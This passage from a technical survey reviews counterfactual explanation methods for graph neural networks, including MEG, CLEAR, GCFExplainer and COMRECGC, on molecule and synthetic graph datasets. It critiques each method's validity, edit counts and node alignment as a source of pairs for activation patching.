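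The similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share, divided by the number that occur in either. If each molecule has 30 fragments and they share 25, the similarity is 25/35, or 0.71. One new atom can change several fragments at once, so Numeroso and Bacciu thought the measure might be too sensitive to small edits.

The second measure is the cosine similarity between the vectors $h_m$ and $h_{m'}$ that the explained model computes for the two whole molecules:

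$$\cos(m,m') = \frac{h_m \cdot h_{m'}}{\|h_m\| \, \|h_{m'}\|}$$

Numeroso and Bacciu see an advantage in measuring similarity with the model's own encodings, but this means that the model under study determines both how small an edit is and whether the prediction changes. If some part of a molecule has no effect on the encoding, edits to that part count as no change, however drastic they would look to a chemist. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, so an edit that doubled every number in the encoding would count as no change either.

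The 2021 experiments used a weighted mix of Tanimoto similarity and the cosine similarity between encodings. In the 2020 paper, three counterfactuals for pentachlorophenol had Tanimoto similarities of 0.28 to 0.31. Three with the same predictions in 2021, presumably the same molecules, scored 0.63 to 0.64 on the mixed measure. If the two measures had equal weight, the cosine similarity was about 0.97, so the encoding would have barely changed direction, even though the predicted solubility fell by a factor of more than 100 in one case.

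Tanimoto similarity is the safer choice for a patching study because it does not depend on the activations the study will examine.

### The toxicity and solubility cases

Numeroso and Bacciu tested MEG on models trained on two datasets, Tox21 for toxicity and ESOL for solubility in water. The 2020 models reached 87% accuracy on Tox21 and a mean squared error of 0.52 on ESOL. The 2021 models did slightly worse on ESOL, with an error of 0.57, and considerably worse on Tox21, with 77% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. An error of 0.57 means a typical solubility prediction was off by a factor of nearly six.

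These are some of the 2020 toxicity cases, with the model's confidence in brackets. The similarity is the cosine measure.

| Original prediction | Edit | New prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic (0.70) | One carbon added | Toxic (0.90) | 0.76 |
| Same molecule | Ring broken | Toxic (0.80) | 0.68 |
| Non-toxic (0.71) | Nitrogen added | Toxic (0.86) | 0.90 |
| Toxic (0.78) | One carbon added | Non-toxic (0.94) | 0.69 |
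| Same molecule | Ring broken | Non-toxic (0.84) | 0.89 |

Numeroso and Bacciu selected these examples and give no success rate for the whole test set. They leave the true toxicity of the edited molecules for experts to determine. They describe the last molecule as potentially dangerous because one extra carbon makes the model classify a toxic compound as safe. But the model is wrong only if the edited compound is still toxic, and one carbon can change a compound's toxicity. Benzene is a known human carcinogen, while toluene, which has one more carbon, is not classified as one. All of these pairs are prediction-flipping, but the published results don't show which are also property-flipping.

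The similarity scores are hard to interpret as well. For the first molecule, breaking a ring gave the lowest score of the published edits, which Numeroso and Bacciu take as a clue that the model may be sensitive to substructures. But for the last molecule, breaking a ring scored 0.89 and adding a carbon only 0.69, so breaking the ring changed the model's encoding less.

In a more extreme case from 2021, the model was 99% confident that a molecule was non-toxic, but became 99% confident that it was toxic after any of three edits: adding a nitrogen, removing a carbon, or adding a carbon with a double bond. It seems unlikely that all three produce a toxic compound. A more natural explanation is that the model is fragile around this molecule. If so, a patching study using these pairs would reveal that fragility and little about toxicity.

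In the solubility cases, removing a sulphur atom from the pesticide phosalone lowered the model's predicted solubility from −5.31 to −6.95, and adding one to another pesticide, thiofanox, also lowered it, from −1.75 to −2.94. Numeroso and Bacciu argue that the two predictions cannot both be reliable, but they could be, because the effect of a sulphur atom can depend on what it is bonded to. Measuring the solubility of the edited compounds would test the predictions better.

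### Why atom edits complicate patching

An added atom has a vector at every layer of the edited run but no counterpart in the original run, so the node alignment has to leave it unmatched and there is no stored value to patch in. A removed atom has the reverse problem, because it has vectors only in the original run.

Breaking a ring keeps all the atoms but changes many neighbourhoods. When a six-atom ring loses one bond, two atoms lose a neighbour, and their vectors can differ between the two runs after the first layer. The difference can reach four of the ring's atoms after the second layer, and all six, along with some of the atoms attached to them, after the third. The models in the MEG experiments had three layers, so patching any atom in the ring at the last layer could change the output, even if the model had responded only to the missing bond.

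Changing a single bond to a double bond is the most convenient of MEG's edits because it keeps every atom and connection in place. But the edit is only useful if the explained model receives bond types as input. Otherwise, the model's inputs for the two graphs may be identical.

### Later molecular searches

*Explaining Deep Graph Networks via Input Perturbation* (Bacciu and Numeroso, 2023) extends the approach from molecules to graphs in general. It uses reinforcement learning to generate a set of graphs similar to the input, then fits a simple, interpretable model to the explained model's predictions on that set. MEG itself transfers poorly to other domains. Prado-Romero and colleagues ran it on 28-node graphs that were either trees or trees with up to three cycles attached. It succeeded on 53% of them, with an average edit distance of about 160, although removing one edge per cycle is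 enough to turn a cyclic graph into a tree.

MMACE, a method by Wellawatte and colleagues, requires no training. It writes a molecule as a string in a notation called SELFIES, in which every string represents a molecule that obeys the valence rules. It makes about 3,000 variants by inserting, deleting or replacing at most two symbols, runs the model being explained on each, and groups the results so that it can return several different counterfactuals. It needs no gradients, so it also works on models that are not neural networks.

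A valid molecule may still be unstable or have strange rings, so Wellawatte and colleagues also offer a version that searches PubChem, a database of known compounds. Changing one symbol can also alter how the software reads later ones, so a two-symbol edit may change more than two atoms, which is a drawback for patching.

*A graph neural network approach for molecule carcinogenicity prediction* uses MMACE's software and gives an example with better chemical support than MEG's. Removing an iodine atom lowered the predicted risk, and adding a nitroso group raised it. Chemists had already linked both groups to mutagenic molecules, so the edits plausibly changed the true property, though this is one example and not a measurement.

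Teufel and colleagues tested this. They call a counterfactual truthful if the true property changes along with the prediction. For numerical predictions, the error ranges around the two true values must not overlap. Checking this requires true values for molecules that are in no dataset, so they used logP, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water, computed with a fixed formula. Up to 95% of the counterfactuals were truthful. For one less accurate type of model, 77% were truthful, and discarding predictions with high estimated uncertainty raised this by nine percentage points.

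These results are encouraging, but logP is an easy case. The best models predicted it almost perfectly, and its formula adds up contributions from individual atoms, so almost any edit changes the true value. Results could be much worse for a toxicity model with 77% accuracy.

*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces whole fragments instead of single atoms. The method removes the 20% of atoms that matter most to the prediction and fills the gap with a generated fragment. One version draws on fragments that occur in the same surroundings in known compounds. On three datasets, its counterfactuals were easier to synthesise than MMACE's but less similar to the originals, so the pairs are more realistic but less minimal. On a dataset about blocking a heart ion channel, for example, the average Tanimoto similarity was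 0.51, compared with MMACE's 0.65.

They also tested keeping every atom and setting the features of the unwanted ones to zero, a shortcut that would be tempting in patching. They took pairs of molecules with a common core and masked everything else, so that a perfect mask would make the two predictions equal. In the simplest setting, the average gap was 2.81 without masking and still 2.08 after zeroing, because the model still received the bonds of the masked atoms. Generated fragments reduced the gap to 1.68 but worked for only 88% of the pairs.

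More recent work pursues realism in different ways. *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate graphs by reversing a gradual corruption of the training data. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) uses a simpler method for molecules. It cuts a single bond outside any ring, keeps one of the two pieces, fills the free valence with hydrogen, and checks the result with standard chemistry software. Sarvmaili cautions that passing this check does not show that anyone could make the molecule or that its properties have changed.

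This last search is the easiest to combine with patching. It never adds an atom or breaks a ring, so every atom in the smaller molecule has a counterpart in the original, as long as the researcher tracks any renumbering by the software. Like CF-GNNExplainer, though, it can only remove things.

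## Generating counterfactual graphs with a trained network: CLEAR

MEG trains a new agent for every molecule and CF-GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for every graph, so both become slow when a patching study needs thousands of pairs. *CLEAR* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a single generator network that produces a counterfactual for any graph in a dataset in one pass. Once trained, CLEAR took 0.01 seconds per counterfactual in the paper's tests, while CF-GNNExplainer and MEG each took more than 20 seconds.

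### From a graph to a counterfactual

CLEAR is a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary VAE has an encoder, which compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that list. CLEAR's decoder builds a counterfactual instead:

1. The encoder receives the graph and the desired label $Y^*$. It outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over latent vectors, which had 32 numbers in the experiments.
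2. CLEAR draws one latent vector $Z$ from this distribution.
3. The decoder receives $Z$ and $Y^*$. It outputs new node features and a probabilistic adjacency matrix, which gives every pair of nodes a probability of having an edge.
4. A separate random draw settles each edge. A pair with a probability of 0.9 gets an edge nine times out of ten.

Sampling another $Z$ gives another counterfactual for the same graph. The generator outputs a probability for each edge, so it can be trained by gradient descent. The final draw from these probabilities makes each edge either present or absent, as patching requires.

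Sampling can also introduce random differences. Even if the decoder assigned probability 0.9 to the original state of every node pair, sampling would change an average of 19 of the 190 pairs in a 20-node graph.

The decoder also builds the whole graph from $Z$, so node 7 in the new graph need not correspond to node 7 in the original. Ma and colleagues add a matching step to align the two graphs. Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that this matching problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The node alignment is therefore only an estimate, and a wrong match during patching would put a stored activation in the wrong node.

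### The loss

An ordinary VAE learns by reproducing its inputs. No dataset supplies correct counterfactuals to reproduce, so Ma and colleagues replace that goal with closeness to the original and a changed prediction. Writing $G'$ for the counterfactual, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[d(G, G') + \alpha \, \ell(f(G'), Y^*)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(Q(Z \mid G, S, Y^*) \,\|\, P(Z \mid G, S, Y^*)\right)$$

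- **Distance.** $d(G,G')$ adds a penalty for changed edges to $\beta$ times a penalty for changed node features. The edge penalty is a cross-entropy: giving an existing edge a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30.
- **Prediction.** $\ell$ is the negative log of the probability that the explained model gives to the desired label.
- **Regularisation.** $Q$ is the encoder's distribution over latent vectors, and $P$ is a simpler one that a small network computes mainly from the desired label. The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Keeping them close helps the decoder handle new latent vectors.

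The expectation $\mathbb{E}_Q$ averages over latent vectors drawn from $Q$. The experiments used $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 10$. CLEAR uses an extra variable, $S$, to model causal relations.

### What "causality" means here

Ma and colleagues give the example of a research team whose grant application has failed. A model might approve the application if the team's members collaborated more. More collaboration might also improve the team's culture, even though culture doesn't affect the grant decision. In that case, a counterfactual that adds collaborations but leaves the culture unchanged would describe an unlikely team. CLEAR aims to change both. In its results, "causality" means that related features move together in the right direction.

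Different causal relations can produce exactly the same data, so Ma and colleagues add the auxiliary variable $S$, a known fact about each graph such as a time index. Graphs with the same $S$ have similar hidden causes, so fewer causal explanations fit the data. The method assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another once $S$ is known. CLEAR-VAE is the version without $S$.

### The three experiments

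Ma and colleagues simulated the labels and the causal relations in all three datasets, although two of the datasets contain real graphs.

Community has 10,000 synthetic graphs, each with two groups of ten nodes. The label depends on the density of the first group. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of an edge within each group, then

$$p_2 = U_2 - 0.15\,p_1$$

where $U_2$ is random within a range set by $S$. A denser first group should therefore go with a slightly sparser second group.

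Ogbg-molhiv contains real molecules, but the label depends on the average of an invented atom feature, and another invented feature rises with it. IMDB-M contains networks of actors who worked together, and its label depends on the density of the whole network, which also raises an invented node feature.

Each cell gives validity, structural proximity (the similarity of the two graphs' edges) and causality.

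| Method | Community | Ogbg-molhiv | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.94 / 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.75 / 0.73 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.90 / 0.72 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.92 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.74 / 0.51 |
| MEG | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.49 / 0.93 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.72 / 0.51 |
| Random edits | 0.53 / 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.67 / 0.43 |
| Random deletions | 0.55 / 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.48 / 0.96 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.75 / 0.53 |

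The comparison used only 20 test graphs per dataset, so CLEAR's lead in validity over CF-GNNExplainer on Community amounts to less than one graph. Its lead in causality is larger, but some other methods score low partly because of the edits they allow. For example, a method that only deletes edges cannot make one group sparser and the other denser. Random edits are a fairer baseline, and CLEAR beats them by 13 percentage points on Community.

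The published label formula can't be quite what Ma and colleagues used. It draws each label at random, with a probability that depends on how far the graph is from the average. This would limit any model to about 74% accuracy on Community and about 51% on the molecules, but theirs reached 95% and 90%. The real labels probably came from a cut-off at the average.

The molecule results are more informative about the choice of pairs than about CLEAR. The true label depends on the average of an atom feature, which adding or removing edges cannot change. Yet random edge edits flipped 48% of the predictions, and CF-GNNExplainer flipped 54%. Every one of those pairs flips the prediction but not the property. CLEAR could edit the feature itself, which helps explain its validity of 0.98.

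Something similar may have happened on Community. A graph in the sparse class needs a denser first group to change class, and deleting edges cannot make it denser. Random deletions flipped 55% of predictions, about as expected if they worked only on dense graphs. If Ma and colleagues' version of CF-GNNExplainer still only deleted edges, the 90% it flipped must include many sparse graphs that the model reclassified as dense after they lost edges.

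CLEAR-VAE's results are more encouraging. Its counterfactuals on Community cluster near the true boundary between the labels, where the first group has about two edges per node. In six graphs that Ma and colleagues traced individually, both CLEAR-VAE and CLEAR moved the density across this boundary. The prediction and the true property therefore mostly change together, but this is a favourable case because the model is accurate and the data has no strong shortcut. A model also tends to make most of its mistakes near the boundary, so a researcher should still compute the density of both graphs in each pair.

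### How many edges CLEAR changes

Ma and colleagues define structural proximity only as "accuracy". If this means the share of node pairs that match, a score of 0.77 on Community corresponds to about 44 changes among 190 pairs. The average graph has only 45 edges, so deleting all of them would score 0.76. (The measure may differ slightly from this reading, because another baseline that only removes parts of the graph scored 0.71.)

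About 13 edits could satisfy both aims, so some 30 of the edits are not needed for either. The first group has 45 possible edges, and the number present varies fairly evenly from 0 to 45, so a typical graph is about 11 edges from the boundary. The causal relation would then require about two more changes in the second group.

The likely cause is the encoder, which averages the node vectors and reduces the graph to 32 numbers. These can record how dense each group is but not which nodes share an edge, so the decoder can't reliably reproduce the original edges. A new random graph generated with the published recipe for Community, using the same densities, would match the original on about 78% of node pairs, almost the same as CLEAR's score. A researcher could test this explanation by giving CLEAR a graph's current label as the desired one and counting how many edges still change.

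CLEAR also made large edits in later tests. Prado-Romero and colleagues ran it on the same small trees and cyclic graphs as MEG. It made 61.7 edits on average, about twice the number of edges in a graph, and succeeded on 50.4% of the graphs. CF², which only deletes edges, succeeded on 49.6%. The two success rates add up to 100%, so CLEAR probably added so many edges that every output had a cycle. That works only when the input is a tree.

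*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) tested CLEAR on 18 datasets. CLEAR's validity ranged from 0 to 90%, and on at least 12 datasets it made more edits than the original graph had nodes and edges combined. The scores depend heavily on the set-up. On a protein dataset, *Beyond Edge Deletion* measured a validity of 0%, while *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability* (Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci, 2025) measured 56%.

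With 44 differences between two graphs of 20 nodes, nearly every node is likely to have different neighbours. Almost any activation could then differ between the two runs, so patching would be unlikely to isolate the change that mattered.

### Realism against minimality

A better generator could avoid most of the unnecessary edits, but the conflict between realistic graphs and minimal pairs would remain. Suppose collaboration causes grants, but a model uses team culture as a shortcut to predict them. A counterfactual that changes both features will flip the prediction, and we can't tell from patching with that pair which feature the model used. A pair that changes only collaboration would reveal the shortcut because the prediction would stay the same.

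But the narrower pair may contain a graph unlike anything in the training data. This hardly matters on Community, because the two groups are only weakly related. It matters more if two features always occur together. If the motif in BA-2Motifs can be identified from edge count, separating the two features requires a graph the model has never seen, such as one with the cycle motif and 26 edges. The model's activations on that graph may then be unusual for reasons unrelated to either feature.

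For patching, it makes sense to start with the smallest edit and check whether the result is still plausible. CLEAR's approach suits a user who wants advice on what to change, because a realistic suggestion is more useful to them than an unrealistic one, even if it involves more changes.

### Other ways to generate counterfactuals

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model whose noise switches edges on and off. The loss rewards both restoring the original edges and changing the prediction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these aims conflict, because drastic edits flip predictions easily but leave the graph far from the original.

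D4Explainer's network processes every pair of nodes directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the graph from a short vector. It also keeps the original nodes and their features, which makes alignment simple. Chen and colleagues report that D4Explainer flipped more than 80% of predictions while changing 5% of the edges, though De Sanctis and colleagues measured much lower flip rates in 2026.

Because D4Explainer can add edges, it can convert one motif into another. Chen and colleagues tested it on graphs that contain a cycle, a grid or a house. Breaking the motif leaves a graph that belongs to none of the three classes, so no prediction for it can be correct. Converting a house into a cycle gives a graph whose true label is "cycle", so the pair is property-flipping as well as prediction-flipping.

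Prado-Romero and colleagues' own method, RSGG-CE, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. The real graphs are those that the explained model assigns to the other class, so the generator learns what the model treats as that class, including any shortcuts the model uses.

RSGG-CE's generator outputs an adjustment to the original adjacency matrix for each pair of nodes. The method first samples from the existing edges, then considers missing edges one at a time until the prediction changes. RSGG-CE made 11.0 edits on the same graphs where CLEAR made 61.7, a large improvement but still far from minimal. It succeeded on 89% of inputs.

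Prenkaj and colleagues' method, GIST, works in the opposite direction. It picks a random graph that already has a different prediction and moves it back toward the input. It compares the result with the input using the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the edges, which summarise the overall structure. By default, it gives 90% of the weight to staying close to the randomly chosen graph.

GIST matched or beat every competing method in validity on eight datasets, but on a molecule dataset its validity rose as its outputs moved further from the input. That distance makes it a poor source of patching pairs. Another problem is that eigenvalues don't identify individual nodes, so a node in the output doesn't correspond to any particular node in the input.

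De Sanctis and colleagues return to a separate gradient search for each graph instead of training a generator. Their method, XPlore, extends CF-GNNExplainer's search so that it can add edges and change node features as well as delete edges. It reached 100% validity on 10 of the 18 datasets.

Those successes often required a very large number of edits. On graphs with about 64 nodes and 64 edges, XPlore made 7.6 times as many edits as there were nodes and edges combined, or roughly 970 per graph. De Sanctis and colleagues argue that similarity between graph embeddings (numerical summaries of whole graphs) matters more than the number of edits, but patching requires pairs that differ in only a few places.

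The search's starting point may be partly responsible. In the main description of XPlore, each missing edge starts at 0 plus a little random noise. Any value of at least 0 counts as an edge, so about half of the missing edges would be present before the search began. A code listing in the appendix uses a threshold of 0.5, which would avoid the problem.

*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) describes a diffusion method that addresses unwanted reconstruction changes more directly. It adds noise to the original graph and finds the random draws that would lead back to that graph under its current label. It then reuses those draws with the desired label, so any differences should come from the change of label rather than new randomness. It searches for the smallest amount of noise that still flips the prediction. Every node also keeps its position, so the method looks better suited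 to patching than CLEAR.

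## One set of counterfactuals for many graphs: GCFExplainer

The explainers described so far return a separate counterfactual for every input. For a dataset of 4,000 molecules, they can produce 4,000 edited graphs, too many to read through for a pattern. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) introduces GCFExplainer, which looks for a few graphs that can each serve as the counterfactual for many inputs. It was the first method to do this for graph classification.

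### Distance, coverage and cost

GCFExplainer measures how far apart two graphs are by graph edit distance (GED), the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Four edits matter more in a small graph than in a large one, so Huang and colleagues divide by the combined size of the two graphs:

$$d(G_1, G_2) = \frac{\mathrm{GED}(G_1, G_2)}{|V_1| + |V_2| + |E_1| + |E_2|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $|E|$ the number of edges.

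Their opening example is a GNN that classifies formaldehyde as mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations) and formic acid as non-mutagenic. Formaldehyde is a carbon atom bonded to one oxygen and two hydrogens, so its graph has four nodes and three edges. Formic acid has five nodes and four edges. Huang and colleagues turn formaldehyde into formic acid with four edits: removing the bond between the carbon and one hydrogen, adding an oxygen, and bonding it to both the carbon and the loose hydrogen. Relabelling one hydrogen as oxygen, adding a new hydrogen, and bonding the two takes only three edits. The GED is therefore 3, and the normalised distance is 3/16, or 0.19.

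A counterfactual is close to an input if the distance between them is at most a threshold $\theta$, which is 0.1 in the main results. Formic acid would not qualify, but the same threshold allows more edits in larger molecules. The average graph in the Mutagenicity dataset has about 30 nodes and 31 edges, so a close counterfactual of similar size can differ by 12 edits.

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of inputs that the explained model puts in one class, and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of graphs that it puts in the other. Coverage is the share of inputs with a close counterfactual in $\mathcal{C}$:

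$$\mathrm{coverage}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\left|\{G \in \mathcal{G} : \min_{C \in \mathcal{C}} d(G, C) \leq \theta\}\right|}{|\mathcal{G}|}$$

Cost is the mean or median, over all inputs, of the distance to the nearest member of $\mathcal{C}$. The task is to choose a set of $k$ counterfactuals with the highest possible coverage. The objective does not include cost, but $\theta$ limits how far a counterfactual can be from an input and still cover it.

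Take five inputs, three candidate counterfactuals and $k = 2$, with these distances:

| Candidate | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | G1, G2, G3 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 | G1, G2 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 | G4, G5 |

Greedy selection picks A first because it covers the most inputs. It picks C next because C covers two more inputs and B covers no new ones. Together, A and C cover every input, with a median cost of 0.08. B and C have a lower median cost, 0.06, but don't cover G3. If each pair of graphs has 100 nodes and edges in total, greedy selection pairs G1 with a graph eight edits away, even though another is only two edits away.

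With three candidates, it is easy to check every combination, but the general problem is NP-hard. Huang and colleagues prove this using maximum coverage, the problem of picking $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. They turn each item into an input graph and each set into a possible counterfactual, and they choose the labels and allowed edits so that a counterfactual is close to an input exactly when its set contains the item. A fast method for finding the best counterfactuals would therefore also solve maximum coverage, for which no fast exact method is known.

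### A random walk through the space of graphs

GCFExplainer searches what Huang and colleagues call an edit map. Each node of this map is a whole graph, and two graphs are neighbours if they differ by a single edit. The map is too large to build in full, so the method explores it with a random walk that starts from an input graph and makes one edit at a time.

The walk is vertex-reinforced, which means that it tends to return to places it has already visited. The probability of moving from graph $u$ to a neighbouring graph $v$ is

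$$p(u,v) \propto w(u,v)\, N(v)$$

where $N(v)$ counts earlier visits to $v$. If two neighbours have equal weight but one has three visits and the other has one, the walk picks the first 75% of the time. (Unvisited graphs need a starting count above zero, or the walk could never reach them.) Only counterfactual graphs gain from repeat visits. Over time, a few of them come to dominate each region of the map, which gives a varied set of candidates.

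The weight $w(u,v)$ equals the importance of the destination:

$$I(v) = p_f(v)\left(\alpha\, \mathrm{coverage}(\{v\}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{gain}(v; \mathcal{S})\right)$$

Here $p_f(v)$ is the probability that the explained model assigns to the other class, $\mathcal{S}$ is the current set of candidates, and the gain is the extra coverage from adding $v$ to $\mathcal{S}$. The parameter $\alpha$ balances covering many inputs against covering new ones.

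At each step, the walk also has a 10% chance of jumping back to an input graph, so it makes about nine edits on average between jumps. It chooses an input already covered by $g$ counterfactual candidates with probability proportional to $e^{-g}$, which makes an uncovered input about seven times as likely to be chosen as one covered by two.

After 50,000 steps, the method keeps the most visited counterfactuals and selects $k$ of them greedily, as in the example. The greedy step guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage possible with those candidates, but the walk may have missed better candidates.

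### Results on four datasets

Huang and colleagues tested GCFExplainer on three sets of molecules (NCI1, Mutagenicity and AIDS) and one of proteins. They explained a GNN with three convolution layers, whose test accuracy was 98% on AIDS and 73% to 80% on the others. For comparison, they applied the same greedy selection to counterfactuals from RCExplainer and CF², and to real graphs of the desired class. Each cell gives the coverage and median cost of ten graphs.

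| Method | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCFExplainer | 27.9% / 0.128 | 37.1% / 0.114 | 14.7% / 0.152 | 10.9% / 0.186 |
| RCExplainer | 15.2% / 0.137 | 32.0% / 0.129 | 9.0% / 0.153 | 8.7% / 0.228 |
| CF² | 17.6% / 0.133 | 30.4% / 0.133 | 3.4% / 0.167 | 3.8% / 0.256 |
| Real graphs | 16.5% / 0.133 | 29.0% / 0.128 | 0.4% / 0.201 | 8.5% / 0.216 |

The paper reports a 46.9% gain in coverage and a 9.5% reduction in cost, which are the relative changes from RCExplainer averaged over the four datasets. In absolute terms, coverage rose by 2 to 13 percentage points, and ten counterfactual graphs still left at least 63% of the inputs uncovered. Some of the gain may come from GCFExplainer's wider choice of edits, since RCExplainer and CF² only delete edges.

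The importance function contributes most to the search. Removing it lowered coverage on NCI1 to 13.3%, below that of both local explainers. Removing the reinforcement lowered coverage only to 24.6%, and choosing the jump targets uniformly lowered it to 27.3%.

In a case study on the AIDS dataset, the model classed four similar molecules as inactive against HIV. The local explainers each deleted two edges, in different places. GCFExplainer found one counterfactual graph within four edits of all four molecules. Its distinguishing feature was an aldehyde group, where the inputs had ketones or ethers. Huang and colleagues point out that aldehydes can inhibit an HIV enzyme, so the pattern makes chemical sense.

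However, ten real active molecules covered only 0.4% of the inactive ones. Active compounds in this dataset are therefore seldom this close to inactive ones, and the model had little training data to support its predictions there. The aldehyde pattern may describe the model's behavior well but not the actual chemistry.

### Shared counterfactuals as patching pairs

To get pairs from GCFExplainer, a researcher matches each input to the nearest graph in the shared set of counterfactuals. The pairs then depend less on the quirks of individual inputs. Villia and colleagues added noise to the inputs and measured the overlap between the sets of edits found before and after, where 1 means the sets are identical. GCFExplainer scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on seven datasets, while CF² scored between 0.30 and 0.83. As with RCExplainer, the edits would also consistently reflect any shortcut the model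 uses across the dataset.

The pairs also depend heavily on the few shared graphs. If 200 inputs have the same counterfactual, any oddity in that graph affects all 200 patching results, so they are far from 200 independent tests.

The graphs in each pair also differ more. For graphs of average size, the median costs in the table correspond to about 10 edits on AIDS, 14 on Mutagenicity, 16 on NCI1 and 42 on Proteins. Even on BA-2Motifs, where one edit is enough, Villia and colleagues report an average of 4.3 edits.

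A more basic problem is that GCFExplainer doesn't match the nodes of the two graphs. The walk may have reached the shared graph by editing a different input, and the neural network that estimates GED outputs only a distance. A researcher therefore has to run a separate graph-matching step before patching any individual node.

Even a perfect match can be ambiguous in ways that matter for patching. The four-edit route from formaldehyde to formic acid keeps both hydrogens and moves one from the carbon to the new oxygen, so patching would put that hydrogen's activation into a hydrogen with a different neighbour. The three-edit route turns the same hydrogen into the oxygen, so patching would put its activation into an oxygen. The route with fewer edits is not obviously better for patching.

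### Shared rules instead of shared graphs

He, Zheng and colleagues (*Global Graph Counterfactual Explanation*, 2024) object that GCFExplainer returns whole graphs and leaves the reader to work out what changed. Their method, GlobalGCE, returns rules for replacing one subgraph with another. It finds subgraphs that occur in many inputs, trains a variational autoencoder to generate a replacement for each, and greedily selects the rules that flip the most predictions.

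This should make alignment much easier, because everything outside the replaced subgraph stays the same. The edits are also more concentrated, which He et al. measure by counting the separate groups of changed edges in each graph. On Mutagenicity, their scores imply about 2 groups for GlobalGCE and about 21 for GCFExplainer.

However, GlobalGCE makes larger edits, with counterfactuals between 1.6 and 8 times as far from the inputs as GCFExplainer's. It also adds unnecessary edges. On a synthetic dataset, one edge was enough to close a four-node path into a rectangle, but GlobalGCE's rule also added both diagonals. GlobalGCE covered 72% to 99% of inputs on five datasets, but its definition of coverage has no distance limit.

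*GCFX* replaces the random walk with a trained generator and then selects greedily. With 50 graphs, it covered 59.8% of inputs on Mutagenicity, compared with 53.3% for GCFExplainer, but its cost was 0.19 rather than 0.15. Coverage and cost were also both higher on the other two molecule datasets. The generator's training loss compares each graph with its counterfactual node by node, which encourages the generator to preserve node order. That order is lost when the summary assigns one input's counterfactual to another input. For patching, it would be better to skip the summary and pair each input with its own generated graph.

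The newest method, from *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026), trains the classifier and its explanations together, so it cannot explain an existing model. It overwrites a few numbers in the vector that represents the whole graph with learned values, then decodes the result into a new graph. The overwriting resembles activation patching, except that the new values do not come from a run on another input.

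Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, make a different criticism of GCFExplainer, that different inputs can need very different edits to reach the same counterfactual. They look instead for changes that many inputs share. In one example, removing a nitro group (a nitrogen and two oxygens) changes the model's prediction for several molecules from mutagenic to non-mutagenic. Nitro groups are a well-known cause of mutagenicity, so these pairs may well be property-flipping too.

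COMRECGC represents each graph $G$ by a vector $z(G)$ of 64 numbers, trained so that distances between vectors approximate edit distances. The change from $G$ to a counterfactual $H$ is the vector $z(H) - z(G)$. Two changes count as common if both lie within a distance $\Delta$ of the same vector. To find such changes, COMRECGC runs five walks at once from different inputs. At each step one walk leads, and each of the others makes the edit that keeps its overall change closest to the leader's. A clustering algorithm then groups similar changes, and a greedy step selects the groups that cover the most inputs.

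With 100 common changes, COMRECGC covered 51.8% of inputs on Mutagenicity. Clustering GCFExplainer's counterfactuals in the same way gave 20.6%. With only ten explanations each, COMRECGC's changes and GCFExplainer's graphs had similar coverage on the three molecule datasets.

A shared change is more useful for patching than a shared end graph, because researchers can average results over many pairs that differ in the same way. But similar vectors do not guarantee identical edits, and the results depend heavily on $\Delta$, which sets how similar the vectors must be. Doubling $\Delta$ from 0.02 to 0.04 raised coverage on Mutagenicity from 52% to 90%. COMRECGC also pairs inputs with any nearby counterfactual that the walks found, so its raw output lacks a node alignment. It does not check whether the edited molecules are chemically possible.

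A researcher can avoid most of these problems by using COMRECGC only to suggest the edit. If the suggested edit is to remove a nitro group, the researcher can delete that group from every molecule that has one, fill the free valence with hydrogen, and rerun the explained model to see which predictions change. Every remaining atom then has a known counterpart in the original molecule.

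## Checking pairs for validity, redundant edits and irrelevant edits

Before patching with an explainer's output, a researcher should re-run the model on the final graph, undo edits to see which ones matter, compare the remaining edits with the ground-truth structure, and judge whether the edited graph is plausible. This order puts the easiest checks first.

### Confirming the flip

The first check is to run the explained model once on each graph, with every edge either present or absent, using the same code that will later do the patching. This exposes prediction flips that occurred only with fractional edge weights. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a proposed counterfactual subgraph for a fixed, deterministic GNN takes polynomial time.

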